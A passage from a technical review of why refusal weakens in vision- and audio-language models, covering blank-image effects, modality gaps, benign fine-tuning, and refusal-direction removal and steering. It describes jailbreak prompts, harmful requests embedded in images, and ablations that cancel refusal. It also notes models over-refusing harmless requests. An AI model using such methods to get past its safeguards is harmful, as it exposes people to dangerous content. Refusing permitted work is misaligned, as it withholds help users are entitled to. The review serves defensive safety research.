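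The 18.8% is far below the 54.4% that Lee, Kim and colleagues measured for the same language model. Much of the gap may come from differences between the tests. A score of 5 requires full compliance, whereas Llama Guard 3 only classifies an answer as safe or unsafe, and WildJailbreak's prompts are harder to refuse than direct requests. The 26.2% on SorryBench is much closer to 18.8%. LLaVA-1.5's recipe also uses more training data than the original LLaVA's.

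The measured damage depends on the test, even for a single tuned model. After training on Alpaca, LLaMA-2 Chat's rate of harmful answers was 16.1% on the 330 requests but only 5.2% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, where Qi and colleagues judged the answers by keyword search. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally led to more harmful answers, while extra passes through the data did not always do so. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the tuning set-up could shift safety results by a surprising amount.

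### Newer models may lose less

Some models newer than LLaMA-2 Chat, which dates from 2023, lose less of their safety when tuned on harmless text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used LoRA to tune two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models on five harmless datasets, for five passes each, and tested them with 1,840 harmful requests. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first pass or two, then less common. By the end, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before tuning, the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model was safer, and only the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, was less safe on average.

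The early rise matters for visual tuning because LLaVA-1.5's recipe makes a single pass through its data, so training would stop near the worst point if the same curve applied. It is far from certain that the curve does apply, since a pass through LLaVA's data has many more examples, and full fine-tuning changes more weights than LoRA does.

In *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), tuning on ordinary harmless data also left three newer models about as safe as before. The exception was training a model to answer harmless questions it used to refuse, which could also make it more willing to answer harmful ones. This might help explain the large loss of safety in LLaMA-2 Chat, which initially refused so many harmless questions. A simple first check would be to count how many of LLaVA's training questions the original model would have refused.

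*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several other explanations, none of which depends on the new training data containing images. One is that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. A model that learns to begin every answer by describing a picture could then become less likely to begin with a refusal. Another is that refusal depends on a small share of the weights, which new training can easily disturb. A third is that a model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in its much longer first training.

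Training on sound can have a similar effect. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning audio models on harmless data suppresses refusal but leaves their ability to detect harm intact.

### When only the image tests reveal the damage

Images could still affect where the damage appears. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained a vision-language model on one narrow subject and then tested it on unrelated ones. They added LoRA weights to both the vision and language layers of Gemma 3 4B, a Google model that already accepts images. The training data consisted of 1,500 photographs of faces with questions and racist answers.

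They then asked the model ordinary questions about everyday photographs and general questions in text. Another model rated the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. With LoRA at rank 128, the average score was 70.71 for questions with images and 41.19 for text. At rank 8, it was 39.12 with images but only 1.19 for text, about the level of an undamaged model, so testing on text alone would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

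This experiment does not show that harmless visual tuning erodes refusal, because the training answers were harmful and the test questions were not requests that a model should refuse. The text and image questions also covered different subjects, so the images may not explain the whole gap between the scores. All the training examples contained images, and the model may have learned to give harmful answers mainly when an image is present. GLM-5.2's projector similarly suppressed reasoning with images but not with text.

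Gulati and Raval also report that a training set with only 10% harmful examples raised the image score to 39.12. That score and its margin of error are identical to those for rank 8 with entirely harmful data, so one of the two results may be a copying mistake. They argue that the harmful behaviour occupies a small part of the model's internal space, because ten directions account for 60% to 70% of the variation in the tuned model's vectors. But they calculated this only for the tuned model, and ordinary differences between the questions could produce the same pattern.

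### The missing control

To find out whether images cause the loss of refusal, researchers would need to train two copies of the same chat model on the same questions and answers, one with the images and the other with written descriptions of them. Both copies would need the same number of training steps, learning rate and system prompt. The researchers would then give both copies and the original model the same harmful requests as plain text, and judge all the answers with the same classifier.

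If both copies lost refusal equally, ordinary fine-tuning would be enough to explain the damage. Any extra loss in the copy trained on images would measure what the images added. Each copy would need several training runs, since small changes in the set-up can affect the results.

The captions and object lists behind LLaVA's original instruction data could serve as the descriptions for such a test. The figures from Qi and colleagues suggest that the copy trained on descriptions would lose most of the refusal that the other copy lost, at least with LLaMA-2 Chat. It is still unclear how much refusal newer language models lose after harmless visual tuning, because the studies of Llama 3 and Qwen3 trained them only on text.

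## Why an image can weaken refusal even when the text model is intact

Attaching a blank image to a question can change whether a model refuses to answer, even though the image contains no information about the question. *VLM-GUARD* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "How can I rob a bank?" LLaVA-1.5 7B refuses this question as text but starts listing steps when a blank image is attached. The weights are the same both times, so a change in weights can't by itself explain the different answers.

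*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger effect in the same model. (Neither group developed LLaVA, whose first author is a different Liu.) The study used 1,110 direct requests from the VLSafe set, in which the text alone makes the harmful intent clear, and 330 jailbreak prompts written to get past refusals.

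| Harmful-response rate, LLaVA-1.5 7B | Text only | With a blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, Liu, Wang and colleagues | 15% | 34% |
| Jailbreak prompts, Liu, Wang and colleagues | 42% | 46% |
| Direct requests, Liu, Shang and colleagues | 1.9% | 56.9% |
| Jailbreak prompts, Liu, Shang and colleagues | 12.7% | 23.9% |

In both studies, adding a blank image weakened refusal mainly on direct requests, which the model mostly refused without an image. Visual instruction tuning weakened refusal more on jailbreak prompts.

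The 56.9% figure may be somewhat too high. Liu, Shang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to classify each answer as safe or unsafe and counted safe answers as refusals, so they may have counted some useless answers as harmful. But they classified the text-only answers the same way, and a difference of 55 points is too large for misclassification alone to explain.

### A shift in the internal state

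The usual explanation is that the language model's refusal training used only text. When LLaVA-1.5 receives an image, the image tokens take some of the attention that would otherwise go to the words. The same question then produces a different vector at the last input position, where the model chooses the first word of its answer. This vector may be unlike any that occurred in refusal training.

Liu, Shang and colleagues plotted these vectors along their two main directions of variation. Text-only inputs formed one cluster and inputs with an image formed another, whether the image was a real photograph, blank or noisy. Liu, Wang and colleagues made a similar plot for harmful and harmless questions, which were largely separate as text but overlapped when each question came with a blank image.

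A distance between the clusters is not enough to weaken refusal, as a simplified model shows. Suppose that a model refuses whenever

w · h > c

where h is its internal state, w is the direction that favours refusal and c is a threshold. An image changes h to h + δ, which changes the left-hand side by w · δ. If w · δ is negative, some harmful requests fall below the threshold and get an answer. If δ is at right angles to w, refusals stay the same however large the shift is. If w · δ is positive, the model refuses more often, including when the request is harmless. The explanation therefore requires images to shift the state away from refusal.

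### Moving the state back towards text

Liu, Shang and colleagues tested the explanation by reversing the shift while the model runs, a method they call CMRM. They replace the state at the last input position, in every layer, with

h* = h_o + α(h_t − h_c)

Here h_o is the state with the original image, h_t is the state with no image, and h_c is the state with a meaningless image. The difference h_t − h_c estimates the effect of an image's presence alone, with the sign reversed, and α sets the strength of the correction. A later formula in the paper subtracts this difference instead of adding it, which is probably a mistake. One version of the method computes the difference for each request. Another needs less computation because it uses one direction per layer for all requests, estimated in advance from a set of examples.

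| LLaVA-1.5 7B | Harmful answers, original images | Harmful answers, blank images | Photo questions | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 61.53% | 56.87% | 79.2 | 68.0 |
| Separate correction for each request | 3.15% | 1.24% | 77.3 | 66.1 |
| Shared correction | 5.41% | 3.60% | 78.7 | 65.9 |

The blank-image result for the separate correction follows almost by definition. With a blank image, h_o and h_c are the same vector, so at α = 1 the formula returns h_t, the text-only state. The model will therefore refuse about as often as it does with text alone.

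The shared correction is better evidence because it can't reproduce the text-only state of each request. The version that Liu, Shang and colleagues estimated from VLSafe alone still reduced the rate of harmful answers to the separate set of jailbreak prompts from 21.52% to 6.06%. Much of the damage therefore seems to lie along a direction that different requests share. *Two Birds, One Projection* (2026) also reports fewer harmful answers from LLaVA 7B and 13B after removing the part of the internal state associated with a blank image.

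The correction lowered LLaVA's scores on the tests of usefulness by about two points or less. It had to cover nearly all the layers, because correcting only layers 5 to 24 left the harmful-response rate at 16.94%. At correction strengths above 1, the model could become too cautious to give informative answers.

VLSafe is an easy case for CMRM because its pictures are irrelevant to the requests. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) retested CMRM on a LoRA-tuned LLaVA with seven sets of prompts and images, some of which put the harmful content in the picture. The average harmful-response rate fell only from 50.4% to 45.2%. On FigStep, which writes the harmful request inside the image, the rate rose from 59.0% to 62.8%. CMRM moves the model's internal state towards the one the text alone would produce, which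 cannot help much when the text alone is harmless.

### Reducing the gap during training

Yang and colleagues then found that, across a few released designs, models with a larger modality gap tended to give harmful answers more often. They measured the gap by comparing the means and spreads of image and text vectors in every layer and adding up the differences. The harmful-response rate had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap measured after instruction tuning, and 0.78 with the gap measured after the projector's first training stage. The gaps at these two stages had a correlation of 0.93, which suggests that most of the difference between models arises when developers train the projector.

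These correlations are weak evidence. The paper refers to five models but names only four: two versions of LLaVA-1.5, ShareGPT4V and MiniGPT-4. With five models, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, and with four it must exceed 0.95. The models also differ in training data and in how much of the language model their developers tuned.

The experiment that followed is more useful, because it changes the gap and keeps the rest of the recipe the same. During the projector's training on captions, Yang and colleagues added a penalty for the distance between image tokens and word embeddings:

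L_gap = (1/mn) Σₐ Σ_b ‖vₐ − t_b‖²

L_total = L_caption + α L_gap

Here v₁ to v_m are the image tokens, t₁ to t_n are the embeddings of the accompanying text, and α keeps the penalty at about the size of the ordinary caption loss. The method is called ReGap.

The penalty sounds as if it matches each part of a picture with the right word, and Yang and colleagues describe it as fine-grained matching. The algebra doesn't support this. Since the word embeddings are frozen, the double sum reduces to

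L_gap = (1/m) Σₐ ‖vₐ − t̄‖² + constant

where t̄ is the average of the text's embeddings. The penalty pulls every image token towards the same point, whether it shows a dog or the grass. Before the change, image tokens were more than 30 times as far from word embeddings as word embeddings were from one another. The penalty may therefore work largely by making the image tokens shorter, so that they disturb the model less, and not by bringing them closer to text in meaning.

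ReGap lowered LLaVA's average harmful-response rate across all seven test sets from 50.4% to 44.8%. Vicuna, the underlying text model, averaged 12.4% when given the requests as text, so ReGap removed only about 15% of the difference between the two models. The largest drop, from 68.3% to 52.0%, was on harmful requests paired with related photographs from the web. On FigStep, the rate barely changed (59.0% before and 58.8% after).

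Greatly reducing the gap produced only a small average gain, which suggests that other causes matter too, at least when the picture contains the harmful request. Applying the penalty in the first three layers or the last layer worked less well than applying it at the input, and on one set the harmful-response rate rose.

The change reduced usefulness only slightly. Yang and colleagues' individual scores on ten vision tests average 47.1 before the change and 46.5 after it, though the paper gives averages of 49.6 and 48.5, which don't match those scores. The largest drop was 2.6 points, on reading text in photographs.

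### The layers where refusal starts

In *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model that refuses to describe a harmful scene from a caption also refuses when shown the picture. They collected 20,531 images of pornography, blood, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes, guns and knives, and had a model write a caption for each. Qwen-VL-Chat refused 86.9% of the captions about guns but only 5.7% of the pictures. Its original text model, Qwen, refused 86.4% of the same captions, so adding vision had barely changed this kind of text refusal.

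To find where refusal begins, Xu and colleagues applied the logit lens to harmful text. For each layer j, they computed how much the probability of each possible next word x had grown since the layer before:

D_j(x) = log( P_j(x) / P_{j−1}(x) )

The researchers treated the first layer where the model's score for a word such as "sorry" rose more than its score for any other word as the start of refusal. To check this, they blocked attention to the harmful words in five layers at a time. Refusals fell most when the blocked layers were the ones the first method had identified.

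In those same layers, the average vectors for a picture and its caption were less similar than CLIP's vectors for the same pair. Xu and colleagues then added the caption's average vector to every image token, again in five layers at a time. The models refused more of the harmful pictures, especially when the vector was added in the identified layers. But the added vector also contains information from the written caption, so the models may have refused because of the caption without interpreting the picture any better.

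Their training method, TGA, builds on these findings. For each training image, they generate a caption and also retrieve a related text from a large collection. The retrieved text goes into the input together with the image. Alongside the usual loss on the answer, they add

L_guide = Σⱼ [ −cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ) + log(1 + exp(cos(Rⱼ, Cⱼ) − cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ))) ]

where Iⱼ, Cⱼ and Rⱼ are the average vectors in layer j for the image, the caption and the retrieved text. The first term pulls the image towards its caption. The second adds a cost that is greatest when the retrieved text is closer to the caption than the image is, which discourages the model from relying on the retrieved text alone.

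Averaged over the seven subjects, the TGA model refused 21.2% of the harmful pictures, compared with 0.9% for LLaVA-1.6 built on the same language model, Mistral 7B. Mistral on its own refused 33.8% of the captions. The TGA model scored 71.7% on ScienceQA, compared with 67.9% for a version of LLaVA-1.5 built on Mistral, and the results on other vision tests were similar.

The retrieved text could explain part of the gain, because the collection included 5,000 harmful texts whose wording might trigger refusal directly. However, TGA still refused more than LLaVA-1.5 without it, and adding it to LLaVA-1.5 did not help much. The choice of what counts as harmful is a greater problem. Many users would consider it over-refusal if a model declined to describe a glass of beer or a kitchen knife, and none of the usefulness tests measured how often TGA refuses harmless pictures.

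### Frozen language models

LLaVA, ShareGPT4V and TGA all have tuned language models, so their results do not separate the effect of tuning from the effect of the image vectors, even when a text-only run uses the same weights. LLaVA's training paired images with helpful answers, so the language model may have learned to answer whenever an image is present. An image would then weaken refusal because of the tuning, even if its vectors would not do so on their own.

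MiniGPT-4 avoids this complication because its developers trained only the single linear layer that connects its image encoder and Q-Former to Vicuna. In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied MiniGPT-4 7B and LLaVA-1.5 7B. They moved the harmful part of each request into a picture, for example by asking how to make "this product" and attaching a photograph of a bomb. For comparison, they replaced the picture with a caption.

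In both models, a linear probe on the middle layers distinguished harmful from harmless requests about 90% of the time with captions, but only about 65% with pictures. When Zou and colleagues trained the probe on captions and tested it on pictures, it classed about 70% of the harmful requests as safe. So the frozen language model showed the same shift as the tuned one. On average, the shift was larger for sets of requests that more often got a harmful answer.

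Yang and colleagues' results for MiniGPT-4 point in the same direction.

| Harmful-response rate, MiniGPT-4 | Original training | With ReGap |
|---|---|---|
| Generated images refined to be more harmful | 48.0% | 37.2% |
| Images optimised to cause harmful answers | 59.5% | 14.8% |
| Related photographs from the web | 55.7% | 38.3% |
| Average | 54.4% | 30.1% |

Neither version alters the language model, so all these changes come from the projector. The average exaggerates the benefit for ordinary images, because the optimised ones account for about 60% of the gain. Without them, the rate falls from about 52% to 38%. Vicuna 7B gave harmful answers to 26.1% of the same requests when they were given as text, but Yang and colleagues do not report a text-only run of MiniGPT-4, which may use a different Vicuna version or prompt format. They also trained MiniGPT-4 on incomplete data, and it could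 not follow the instructions in the other test sets.

Xu and colleagues tested InstructBLIP, a successor to BLIP-2 that also keeps its language model frozen. It refused 39.3% of captions about guns but only 0.75% of the pictures. An intact text model therefore doesn't guarantee refusal when the input includes an image.

These results don't settle why images weaken refusal. Even with a frozen language model, the projector may have learned to produce image tokens that encourage compliance, just as GLM-5.2's projector learned to suppress reasoning. A blank image could carry the same signal because it passes through the same projector, as did the noise that Liu, Shang and colleagues put into the pictures. Replacing the image tokens themselves with random vectors of equal length would help to separate the effect of a learned signal from that of unfamiliar vectors. If refusal still fell, unfamiliar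 vectors would be enough to weaken it.

No published study seems to have tested how a blank image affects refusal in both frozen and tuned versions of the same model. LLaVA's recipe could produce both versions, one with only the projector trained and one with the language model tuned on the same examples. Comparing how much the blank image reduces refusal in each version would show how much tuning adds to the image's effect.

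### Whether restored refusal proves the cause

An intervention can increase refusal without undoing whatever weakened it. A system prompt to refuse everything would eliminate harmful answers, but that wouldn't show that the prompt's absence had caused them. Likewise, increasing refusal by changing a model's internal state doesn't by itself show what had weakened it.

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, computed a refusal direction from text by subtracting the average state for accepted requests from the average state for refused ones. Strengthening this direction made three newer models refuse more unsafe images, so refusal learned from text has some effect on images. But making the same change at one layer of Gemma 3 4B caused the model to refuse 96.4% of safe images.

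Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, raised refusal by instructing three models to decline whenever an answer was uncertain or not visible in the image. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had answered every question in a standard photo test, then declined about a third of them. The paper labels its refusal rates as percentages, but they appear to be fractions. The models' internal predictions still depended on the image when they declined, and suppressing refusal-related states restored the answers. Refusal can therefore rise or fall while the model's access to the image stays much the same.

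CMRM's separate correction partly protects against this problem. It moves each request towards its own text-only state, so a harmless request should move towards a state in which the model would answer. The shared correction lacks this protection, and neither ReGap nor TGA works request by request. ScienceQA and ordinary photo questions would reveal a model that refuses nearly everything, but they contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous. None of the three studies tests such requests in its main results, though XSTest provides a test for text. A random shift of the same size would be another useful control, since any large disturbance might stop a model from giving a coherent harmful answer.

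A probe may find a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests but has no influence on the model's answer. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) lists several recent examples. The measurements in MiniGPT-4 are therefore better evidence that images change the model's internal state than that this change causes the harmful answers.

### Recognising harm but not refusing

In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) dispute the view that images make a harmful request look safe to the model. They point out that studies like that of Zou and colleagues also make the text vaguer, which may cause part of the effect. Some harms, such as tax fraud, are also harder to show in a picture than a bomb is.

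Wei and colleagues added images to harmful requests without changing the text. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, a blank image alone raised the rate of harmful answers by 28 points on one set of requests. Linear probes on the middle and later layers could almost perfectly distinguish harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about danger or illegality. The researchers conclude that the model recognises the harm but fails to refuse.

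To measure the part of an image's effect that matters, they take the direction d from the average refused request to the average answered one, with length one, and compute

s = (h_with image − h_without image) · d

The value of s was higher for harmful requests that the model answered than for those it refused, and close to zero for harmless requests. The repair subtracts s · d from the internal state and leaves the rest of the image's effect unchanged. The paper reports that this reduced harmful answers in three models and preserved their usefulness on harmless tasks.

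Part of this result follows from the definition of d. Because d points from refused requests towards answered ones, answered requests will tend to lie further along it. Wei and colleagues reduce this circularity by computing d from one dataset and using it on others. The probes are also weaker evidence than they seem that the model recognises harmful requests, because harmful and harmless requests contain different words. A probe could detect that difference even if the model didn't use the words' meaning to decide whether to refuse.

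The two accounts may describe different situations. When the text states the harm, the model has the words it needs to recognise it, so the failure probably comes later. When only the picture contains the harm, the model may not connect it with the request. In both cases, the part of the shift that affects refusal matters more than the total distance between image and text vectors, as in the simplified model above.

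### Images that make models more cautious

Not every model refuses less often when a blank image is added. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached the same blank image to harmful requests and to harmless requests that sound suspicious. The harmful requests differed between models, so the changes are comparable only within each model.

| Model | Harmful answers, text → blank image | Refusal of suspicious-sounding harmless requests, text → blank image |
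|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 48% → 81% | 4% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4% → 7% | 38% → 37% |
| InternVL3-8B | 5% → 2% | 48% → 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6% → 1% | 12% → 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18% → 0% | 12% → 63% |

The blank image increased LLaVA-1.5 7B's harmful answers by 39 points, consistent with the earlier studies. Pixtral also became much less safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became safer but refused most of the harmless requests that sounded suspicious. The changes for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 were small enough to be due to chance.

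Zhang and colleagues found that a large blank image, which took up 2,304 tokens, raised Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal of harmless requests from 54% to 86%. When they instead added about the same number of tokens of filler text, the rate stayed at 54%, so the effect does not come from the longer input.

D'Incà and colleagues could not inspect the internal states of the commercial models, but they found a possible reason in open ones. In Gemma 3, both safe and unsafe images moved the internal state towards the text model's refusal direction. Zou and colleagues had found that images moved the internal states of LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 the opposite way. In the simplified model, w · δ would be positive for Gemma 3 and negative for the two older systems.

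Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten recent models with 472 harmful requests. Adding a blank image changed the refusal rate by less than four points in seven of them. In the other three, it lowered refusal from 79.2% to 71.8% in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and from 90.7% to 85.2% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and raised it from 85.6% to 95.6% in Qwen3-VL-2B. For most of these models, the presence of an image alone is no longer a serious weakness.

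Refusal still depends mainly on text. Li and colleagues found about 88 neurons per model that contribute to refusing harmful text, and refusal fell substantially when they set these neurons to their usual values for safe requests. When they repeated the search with harmful pictures, they found at most nine neurons per model, and disabling them had no consistent effect. Given a neutral text prompt, InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the harmful pictures, but 89.2% of pictures with the harmful request written in them.

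The newer models have had far more training on images than a frozen language model with an adapter, and probably some safety training with images. A developer therefore can't use their results to predict how an adapter will affect refusals. In GLM-5.2, image and text vectors remain largely separable even in the last layer, but that separation doesn't show whether an image would make the model refuse less, more or about as often as before.

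## Refusal of spoken requests and where in the model it depends

Speech is a cleaner test than pictures of whether refusal carries over to a new kind of input, because a synthetic voice can read a harmful typed request aloud without changing the words. If the audio model recognises those words, its language model has the information it needs to identify the request as harmful.

### The same request, typed and spoken

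*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 audio models on 246 harmful requests, each in typed and spoken form. On average, the models gave harmful responses to 17.0% of the typed requests and 21.5% of the spoken ones. Across all the tests, which included prompts written to get past refusals, LLaMA-Omni and VITA-1.0 gave harmful answers more often to speech. Peng and colleagues attribute this to a lack of safety training on audio. SpeechGPT and Spirit LM gave harmful answers more often to text, apparently because they understand speech poorly.

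Recent models are not substantially less likely to refuse a plain harmful request when it is spoken rather than typed. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of Qwen3-Omni, Kimi-Audio, Mimo-Audio, Gemini 3 and GPT-4o-Audio. All the open models and GPT-4o-Audio refused more than 91% of plain harmful requests. Gemini-3-Pro refused 92.1% of spoken requests and 82.5% of those typed in English.

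That parity did not hold for every kind of refusal. The same study also tested requests to repeat, format or save credentials such as account numbers, which the models should have refused. Gemini-3-Pro disclosed the credential in response to 23.9% of typed requests and 77.7% of spoken ones. Kimi-Audio and Qwen3-Omni disclosed it slightly less often when the request was spoken, but both did so more than 60% of the time in either form.

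A low refusal rate need not mean many harmful answers. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested two models with 1,400 unsafe prompts in a single synthetic voice and counted only the prompts that the models had understood. Phi-4-multimodal refused 50% of them and Qwen2-Audio refused 46%. About 40% of the answers were neither refusals nor harmful, and only 10% to 11% were harmful. Refusal rates varied widely by subject. Phi-4 refused 85% of requests to violate someone's privacy but 10% of prompts on controversial topics. The relative decline in safety from text to speech was 22% for Phi-4 and 31% for Qwen2-Audio.

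Developers often tune the language model when they add audio, so an audio model's response to a typed request doesn't show how the original text model would have responded. *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models*, a survey by Yang, Ho and Lee (2025), reports that audio models are considerably less safe than the text models they came from, and that they often accept spoken requests they refuse in writing. The comparison with the original text models combines the effects of tuning and sound. Comparing spoken with written requests isolates the effect of sound, but that finding comes from older models than those in *VoxSafeBench*.

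### Removing one direction at a time

In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) investigated which part of an audio model its refusals depend on. A synthetic voice read 588 harmful requests, most of them from AdvBench, in 14 categories. Each had a harmless counterpart on the same subject. For example, the counterpart to a request to write malware was a question about how incident responders contain malware.

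Foo and Lee measured how strongly a model leans toward refusal when it picks the first token of its answer:

G = log Σ_{t in R} exp(z_t) − log Σ_{t in C} exp(z_t)

z_t is the model's score for token t. R is a fixed list of words that usually open a refusal, such as "I'm", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and C is a list of words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure" and "Here". G is the logarithm of the ratio of R's total probability to C's. G averaged 6.85 for harmful requests to Qwen2.5-Omni, so a refusing opener was typically about 940 times as likely as a compliant one.

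At several points in the model, they subtracted the average internal state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones to get a direction. They then removed the part of the state along this direction, one point at a time, and measured the change in G. They computed the directions from ten categories and tested them on 238 harmful requests from the other four.

| Point of removal in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in G |
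|---|---|
| Projector output, one direction | −0.013 |
| Projector output, 16 directions together | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 of 28 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |
| Layer 16, direction from natural harmless prompts | −1.79 |

Removing random directions changed G by no more than 0.02. The change at layer 16 canceled the model's lean toward refusal, lowering the average from 6.85 to −0.25. The effect was still about half its maximum at layer 26.

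Refusal seems to depend on the sound, even though the effect at the projector was tiny. When Foo and Lee replaced the encoder's output with zeros, G fell by 4.7 on a sample of 16 clips. At the projector, they averaged the output over each clip before computing its direction. This may have diluted any signal from a harmful word, which takes up only a few audio tokens, at a different place in every clip. The tiny effect makes it unlikely that one shared direction in the projector's output controls refusal, but a more scattered signal remains possible.

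The direction at layer 8 separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.997, yet removing it hardly changed G. High probe accuracy at a layer therefore doesn't establish that refusal depends on the direction found there. Later layers may have compensated for the removal. Removing the directions in layers 8 to 15 together lowered G by 6.01, but layer 15 has a large effect by itself, so this test can't show whether they did.

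The size of the effect at layer 16 is less certain than its location. The harmful requests were natural commands, while the harmless ones followed templates, so the direction may partly reflect style. With natural harmless prompts from XSTest, the effect shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, which was still far larger than the 0.03 at layer 8. The 1.79 could be too low because XSTest's prompts are meant to sound alarming. If some of them moved the model toward refusing, subtracting their average would have removed part of the refusal signal.

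### How far refusal carries over from text

To compare speech with text, Foo and Lee typed the same prompts into Qwen2.5-Omni's language model and computed a second direction at layer 16. Removing this text-derived direction while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the audio-derived one. On typed prompts, removing the audio-derived direction had 73% of the effect of removing the text-derived one. Shared wording explains only part of this similarity, because the effect on 47 paraphrased requests was 75% as large as on the original wording.

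Typed and spoken requests therefore seem to trigger refusal through largely the same mechanism. All the clips were readings of written prompts, so the model may build something like a transcript in its early layers and respond to that. If so, refusal learned from text would work on speech, but only when the words themselves express the harm. The test also used the language model inside the finished system, not the original Qwen2.5, so it doesn't show whether the mechanism is the same in both.

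The four other models had the same pattern, with much larger effects in the middle and late layers than at the connection to the audio encoder.

| Model | Harmful speech refused | Average G | Largest listed change in G | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 (layer 16) | 75% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 (layer 20) | 24% |
| Voxtral Mini | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 (layer 18) | 49% |
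| Ultravox 0.4.1 | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 (layer 20) | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 (layer 20) | 0% |

The change for Audio Flamingo 3 is not comparable with the others, because its direction came from the same prompts used in the test. The last column shows that G, which is based on one token, does not fully predict refusal, since DeSTA2.5 kept refusing after its G fell by about 6. DeSTA2.5 and Ultravox leaned more strongly toward refusal at the start, which may be why removing the direction changed fewer of their answers.

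DeSTA2.5 is the most direct evidence that refusal can come from the text model. It refused 87% of requests using a frozen Llama 3.1, whose weights are unchanged from Meta's training. However, it also receives a written transcript of the speech, which might be enough on its own to trigger refusal. Ultravox refused 83% without a transcript. Its developers froze the language model in version 0.4, and if they did the same in 0.4.1, the version tested, its result is stronger evidence than DeSTA2.5's. Foo and Lee don't report how often either language model refuses the same requests in writing, so both systems may still refuse less often when the requests are spoken.

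Both adapters learned to make the language model respond to sound as it would to a written version, which may have helped preserve its refusals. Other systems lost more of their refusals. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni share the same 7-billion-weight text model, but one refused 68% of the harmful requests and the other refused all of them. LLaMA-Omni refused almost nothing, so Foo and Lee left it out of the analysis. Starting with a text model trained to refuse is evidently not enough, because the refusal also has to survive any tuning and the adapter has to deliver speech in a form that triggers it.

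### Steering audio models with a direction from text

A repair called SARSteer also takes its refusal signal from text. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, compared a model's internal states for harmful recordings with and without the written sentence "I cannot assist with that." The average difference gives a refusal direction v. Adding it to every state could make the model refuse harmless requests too, so they first remove the part of v that lies along the ten main directions of variation among harmless recordings:

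v′ = v − UUᵀv

where the columns of U are those ten directions. While the model writes its answer, they add a small multiple of v′ to its internal state.

On one set of spoken requests, this reduced Qwen2-Audio's harmful-response rate from 51.6% to 10.8% and Kimi-Audio's from 15.6% to 10.0%. To check for over-refusal, Lin and colleagues paired each harmful request with a similar harmless one, such as asking how to get an official bank statement instead of how to fake one. They averaged the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests not refused. This score rose from 70.2% to 80.0% for Qwen2-Audio and from 61.4% to 88.8% for Kimi-Audio.

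Steering Qwen2-Audio with two directions computed from recordings raised its harmful-response rate to 84.0% and 90.8%. Lin and colleagues conclude that speech states are unsuitable for steering. One of these results supports this only weakly, because the direction pointed from harmful requests towards harmless ones, and according to Foo and Lee's measurements, moving that way should reduce refusal. The other direction pointed from answered requests towards refused ones, so the rise in harmful responses is harder to explain. The text-derived directions that D'Incà and colleagues used on images also worked on video.

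### Tuning on harmless speech

Audio models can easily stop refusing spoken requests when developers tune the language model. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (April 2026), Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tuned three audio models on harmless recordings. They froze the audio encoders and added LoRA weights to the language models, so any change in refusal had to come from the language models.

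The main training set contains 6,083 spoken factual questions in 11 regional accents of English. The table gives the harmful-response rates on two sets of spoken requests after tuning on random samples of those questions.

| Model and test | Before tuning | 25% of the questions | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio, AdvBench | 4.6% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 32.7% |
| Kimi-Audio, SafetyBench | 14.2% | 12.8% | 12.5% | 25.5% |
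| Audio Flamingo 3, AdvBench | 7.7% | 13.9% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| Audio Flamingo 3, SafetyBench | 11.7% | 19.6% | 21.8% | 24.7% |
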